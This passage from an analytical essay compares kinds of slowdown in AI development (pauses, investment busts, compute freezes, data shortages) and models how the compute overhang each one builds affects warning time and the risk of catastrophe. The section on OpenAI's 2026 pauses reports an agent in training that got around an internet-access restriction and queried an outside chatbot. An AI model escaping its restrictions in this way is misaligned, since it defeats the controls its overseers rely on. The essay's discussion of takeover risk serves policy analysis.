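An expiry date is public, so governments and developers can prepare for it. Companies could order networking equipment and reserve data centres in advance, and might start the first large run on the day the pause ends. By Gan's formula, the climb to the final level would take only 3.6 months after a 36-month pause. A known date also makes cheating less tempting towards the end, because a developer gains little from starting a secret programme once there is too little time left for it to catch up.

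A legislature usually debates a repeal for months, but a court can strike down a rule in a day. Once the rule is gone, companies could move chips from serving customers to training within weeks. Heninger doubts that bans end cleanly, and a repeal may leave licences or reporting duties in place that slow the first training runs.

Supporters of a pause say critics wrongly assume it would end suddenly. One argued in an online debate that the pause was meant to last until permanent regulation was ready. A critic replied that calling a pause a stopgap does not guarantee that permanent rules will follow. If they don't, the pause ends when it expires or is repealed, with nothing to replace it.

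When a treaty collapses, several conditions for a jump in AI progress occur together. Both countries drop their limits at the same time, and each is likely to add public money because it fears the other. One side may also have trained secretly for months before the other finds out. Companies might stop publishing their safety research.

Raising the limit gradually avoids releasing all the unused compute at once. If the government started from the 5 per cent limit on capability research and doubled the permitted share every year, companies would be back at 50 per cent after 3.3 years. By the square-root relationship, each doubling would speed up research about 1.4 times. Researchers and regulators could study the models from one step before allowing the next. But some compute would remain unused until the last step, so a jump is still possible if the rule collapses partway, though it would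 be smaller after each step.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice in 2026. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares OpenAI's models for release. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said in its incident report, quoted by the Press Trust of India, that it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools.

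Neither interruption was long enough to build up much of an overhang. At the 2.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated, OpenAI's compute stock grows 3 per cent in two weeks. Even if the second pause was still in force in late November, about two months later, the stock would have grown by only about 14 per cent. Any jump from that would be too small to distinguish from the normal differences between one model and the next.

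Other companies also kept training, so frontier development had not stopped. OpenAI could learn from their published work when it resumed, and that would make it hard to tell how much of its later progress came from stored compute. Testing the overhang argument would require a pause of at least a year that bound all the leading developers while chips kept arriving, with capability measured the same way before and after.

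## Which stalls shorten warning time: the kinds compared

The table sets the four kinds of stall side by side.

| | Investment bust | Compute freeze | Data shortage | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What accumulates | Idle chips | Methods that need larger training runs | Chips that customers are using | Chips, and methods tested only in small runs |
| What decays | Chips, research teams, chipmakers' capacity | Chips that nobody replaces | Investors' patience | Experience with the largest runs |
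| What ends the stall | Investors return | New factories and power plants, or the end of a cap | Somebody finds the data or the method | Expiry, repeal, a court ruling or the collapse of a treaty |
| Slowest step after release | Persuading investors to pay for new chips | Building | Learning to scale an immature method | Linking enough chips for one run |
| Who holds the overhang | Cloud companies and their lenders | Researchers at the laboratories | Owners of chips, and whoever makes the discovery | Every company or state with a large stock of chips |
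| Can outsiders see it? | Mostly, in rents and unsold servers | Hardly | The chips, but not the discovery | The chips, but not secret methods |

### The same three years in each kind

Suppose that each year before a stall, the largest training run grows fivefold, algorithms become three times as efficient and the chip stock triples. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. Suppose also that each stall lasts three years.

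During the data shortage and the pause, the chip stock keeps tripling. Afterwards, a developer can give its next run the same share of its chips as before, without reducing service to its customers. Nobody adds chips during the freeze or the bust, but in the bust the developer can use every chip that still works, which by the earlier estimate allows a run 3.4 times as large as the last one.

The gain from unused methods is harder to estimate. At the low end of each range, developers have already put every new method into a model, so no gain is waiting. At the high end, every method found in the three years goes unused until the release. With a growing supply of chips, researchers could find methods that raise efficiency by a factor of 27. With a fixed supply, the factor is about 4.3, using the rule from the section on compute that efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year. That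 is a high estimate for a bust, because researchers would also be leaving.

| Three-year stall | Chips | Methods | Effective compute waiting | Equivalent at the old rate | Months needed to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment bust | 3.4 times | 1–4.3 times | 3.4–15 times | 5–12 months | 4–6 |
| Compute freeze (shortage) | 1 | 1–4.3 times | 1–4.3 times | 0–6.5 months | 11–60 |
| Data shortage | 27 times | 1–27 times | 27–729 times | 15–29 months | about 6 |
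| Pause with a sudden end | 27 times | 1–27 times | 27–729 times | 15–29 months | 4–8 |

The last column gives rough estimates in months, counted from when the obstacle is gone. After a bust or a pause, a developer needs a month or more to bring the chips together and about three months for the training run. A cautious developer would split the 27-fold increase after a pause into two runs. For the data shortage, I assume developers scale up tenfold every four months, as they did with reasoning training.

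The freeze has such a wide range because the methods stored up during it help only as training runs grow. A 4.3-fold increase takes 11 months if runs grow fivefold a year again. The same increase takes about five years if factories restart at their old output and training keeps its share of the chips. If lifting a legal cap allowed a run ten times as large at once, it would release 10 to 17 months of progress.

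Only the high cases of the data shortage and the pause meet the definition of an abrupt resumption. In both, almost two and a half years of progress happens in four to eight months. In the low case of the pause, progress runs at two to four times the old rate. A bust can also produce a few months of steep progress, but only once. The figures for the data shortage leave out any progress the new method adds, which nobody can estimate before the method exists.

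### What outsiders can see

A regulator who can count chips can estimate during the stall how large the next training run might be. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that methods are much harder to monitor. Research on algorithms needs no equipment as conspicuous as a large data centre, although it uses compute for experiments, which gives inspectors some way to track it.

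In a data shortage, the regulator would know how much compute is stored up but not when it would be released. In a pause with a fixed end, the regulator would know both. In a freeze, the overhang is hidden in laboratories' unpublished work, but it is small.

Secret projects are the exception, because better methods can make up for a large gap in compute. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. In the three-year example, the larger project would catch up about nine months before the release.

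The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the catch-up for the larger project could take from 17 months to almost four years. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, but AI researchers might offset that. He also cites the Soviet Union, which ran a huge bioweapons programme for many years under a treaty without effective verification. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret work on algorithms would be far more frightening than inspections of data centres.

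### Whether the jump crosses the dangerous range

A steep jump does not shorten warning time if it ends below the level at which the danger first shows. Suppose the danger becomes plain x months of progress above the frontier, and a system that can cause the harm lies W months above that, both measured at the old rate. If the stall has stored J months of progress and developers use them all at once, then

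warning time = W − (J − x)

The result cannot fall below zero or rise above W. The table sets W to six months, as in Gan's example at the start, and takes J from the three-year stalls.

| Three-year stall | Danger begins 3 months of progress above the frontier | 12 months above | 24 months above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute freeze | 2.5–6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Investment bust | 0–3.6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
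| Data shortage or pause | 0 | 0–3.4 months | 0.8–6 months |

The freeze leaves more warning in practice than the table shows, because developers can use the stored methods only as new chips arrive. A data shortage may also leave more warning than shown if developers scale the new method in steps, as they did with reasoning models, though those steps may be only months apart. After a pause, one large training run could skip all the models in between, and evaluators would have to rely on snapshots saved during training.

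If the danger was already plain when the stall began, every kind of stall lengthens the warning time, because the three years of the stall count as warning. A single stall can therefore lengthen the warning for one danger, such as hacking, and remove it for another that lies further up. Nobody knows x for dangers that have not yet appeared.

### Whether the stall added useful time

Even if a jump comes without warning at the end, governments and researchers have had three extra years. People disagree about how much those years are worth.

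Stein-Perlman's AI Impacts post compares two years of progress spread over two years with two years of no progress followed by an instant jump of the same size. He prefers the smooth path because late months are valuable for safety research and, he argues, because living with weaker models helps governments, standard-setters and auditors prepare. He also separates training from deployment. Safety researchers could get most of the benefit without a public launch if laboratories shared unreleased models with them. Society's preparation depends mostly on wide use, though a frightening demonstration can partly substitute for it.

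*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that safety progress is fast just after AGI arrives, because researchers can then study the real system instead of its forerunners. Bostrom expects the fastest progress to last a few weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress and then several years at roughly the pace before AGI.

If his rates mean the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year, three years of early work removes 14 to 27 per cent of the risk, while the first 3.6 months of work with the real system removes 30 per cent. In one of his cases it is best to speed up beforehand and launch after 1.3 years instead of the default five. An early pause can also reduce political support for a later one, because people who saw no benefit from the first may refuse another.

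But researchers could still get that final burst after a jump, because a developer that reaches AGI quickly could stop before deploying it. The kind of stall matters because it affects how many rivals reach AGI at the same time. Whoever makes the discovery that ends a data shortage may have a lead, and could use it to slow down without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". When a pause ends, many companies can start large runs on the same day, and none of them can wait safely unless the others do.

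Carlsmith thinks even a temporary delay is worthwhile, and that the first few years are the most valuable because researchers can solve the easiest safety problems then. Extra time also helps with other dangers of AI, such as biological attacks, authoritarian use and mass disruption. He compares the gain with the background risks that continue during a delay, which he puts at about 0.75 per cent a year for an individual's death and 0.1 per cent a year for an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. On those figures, a delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year.

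Bostrom assumes a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year and counts only people alive today. Both choices favour shorter delays, and Carlsmith considers the death rate too high. Carlsmith accepts that overhangs could harm a society that hasn't adapted to the progress they contain. But he thinks it misleading to picture a single pause followed by the same race, and would prefer checks that apply again at each new level of capability.

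Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that longer timelines let people working on the problem build up resources and understanding before the critical period, but that authoritarian countries would probably control more of the future.

Gan has calculated when a year's pause most reduces the risk of catastrophe, assuming the laboratory moves its research compute into safety work and then follows its original path at the original pace. In the basic scenario it is best to pause at the very start, which cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. A later start is clearly better only if safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve and half of what researchers learn early stops applying to later models. The best time to start is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. This is evidence that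 extra time is valuable early on, but not when a jump follows, since the calculation assumes the laboratory does not catch up.

The three years would also be more useful in some kinds of stall than in others. A bust would probably cost safety researchers their jobs along with everyone else, although universities might get cheap chips. In a freeze, safety work competes with customers and capability research for a fixed supply. A data shortage leaves plenty of compute for running current models as safety researchers, but legislators may lose interest after years of disappointing progress, as Sandberg feared. A pause at least has a stated purpose, and a government can require companies to use the spare chips for safety research.

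### Danger per month and danger per step

Gan's risk accounting gives a different reason why a fast restart might be harmless, or even helpful. It treats catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control and separates two sources of danger. *State hazard* is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in operation. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving up to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Without any safety progress, the total over the climb from F = 0 to F = 1 is

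H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Here h(F) is the danger per month at capability F, t′(F) is the months the laboratory spends per unit of capability, and k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Speed appears only in the first integral, so a laboratory that advances more slowly spends more months at each level and faces more state hazard but the same step hazard.

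A 12-month pause at the start therefore adds 0.028 to H while the laboratory holds the initial model, a small amount because that model is not very dangerous. After the restart, the laboratory has more compute and spends less time at each of the higher, more dangerous levels, which lowers H by 0.201. Overall, H falls from 1.386 to 1.213, and the probability falls from 75 per cent to just over 70, which is the 4.7-point gain reported earlier.

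A pause removes about the same amount of risk whenever it starts, but the risk added by waiting grows with the danger of the model the laboratory is holding. The two are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and a later pause raises the overall risk. If models at every level were equally dangerous per month, even an early pause would raise the overall risk, because the laboratory would still finish about five months late.

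These figures rest on judgements. The 75 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes an even split between state and step hazard, and that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the climb. Gan notes that forecasters at Samotsvety put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Starting from 10 per cent, the same pause would lower the risk by only about 1.2 points.

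The pause could increase the risk of catastrophe if danger rises faster than speed, a caveat Gan takes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026). The pause's benefit disappears once the average step becomes a quarter more dangerous, and the laboratory moves 1.35 to 2 times as fast after the pause. If a step taken twice as fast is twice as dangerous, the pause raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 78 per cent.

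The choice of assumption matters far more for a three-year stall. Suppose again that safety research achieves nothing. If research and chip deliveries both stop, the stall stores nothing, and three years of waiting raise the probability from 75 to 77 per cent. If chips keep arriving at Gan's rate, the laboratory climbs five times as fast afterwards. The probability then falls to 62 per cent if danger per step does not depend on speed, but rises to 95 per cent if danger per step is proportional to speed. The largest overhang therefore gives the lowest probability on one assumption and the highest on the other, and no existing measurement can decide between them.

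Safety research could outweigh all of this. Gan fits the model to the AI Futures Project's judgement that a regime of outside risk assessments would cut the probability from 75 to about 40 per cent. He treats that regime as a one-year delay with no growth in compute. That fall of about 35 points is more than seven times the gain from catching up.

### Combined stalls

One stall can cause another. A data shortage weakens the feedback loops in which better models attract money and talent, and it may lead investors to conclude that further spending is pointless.

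Suppose spending on chips stops after the first year of the three-year data shortage. The stock has tripled by then, but two years later only 74 per cent of it still works. A developer then has 2.2 times its original chips, instead of the 27 times it would have had if buying had continued. If the share used for training stays the same, that increase is worth about three and a half months of progress at the old rate. If customers had also left, the developer could use all its chips for a training run about 15 times as large as its last, worth a year of progress.

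A bust therefore shrinks the overhang that the data shortage built. The overhang is largest just before investors lose patience, so a discovery then would produce the steepest jump. Two years into the bust, fewer chips would be available to exploit a discovery, although the discovery might bring investment back quickly, as ChatGPT did.

A pause can also turn into a bust. Bostrom lists economic recession and general pessimism among its possible side effects, and either would cut orders for chips. A government could also reduce chip production deliberately by limiting it along with training. If a treaty stopped chip production after the first of its three years, the factor of 27 in the common example would be 3, ignoring wear on the chips. Algorithms would still improve, so Carlsmith suggests compute limits that tighten over time.

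A pause during a data shortage stores the largest overhang of any combination. If researchers found a way around the shortage while the pause still forbade large runs, they could refine the method at small scale for years. When the pause ended, developers would have the chips, the method and some experience with it, while outsiders might know only about the chips.
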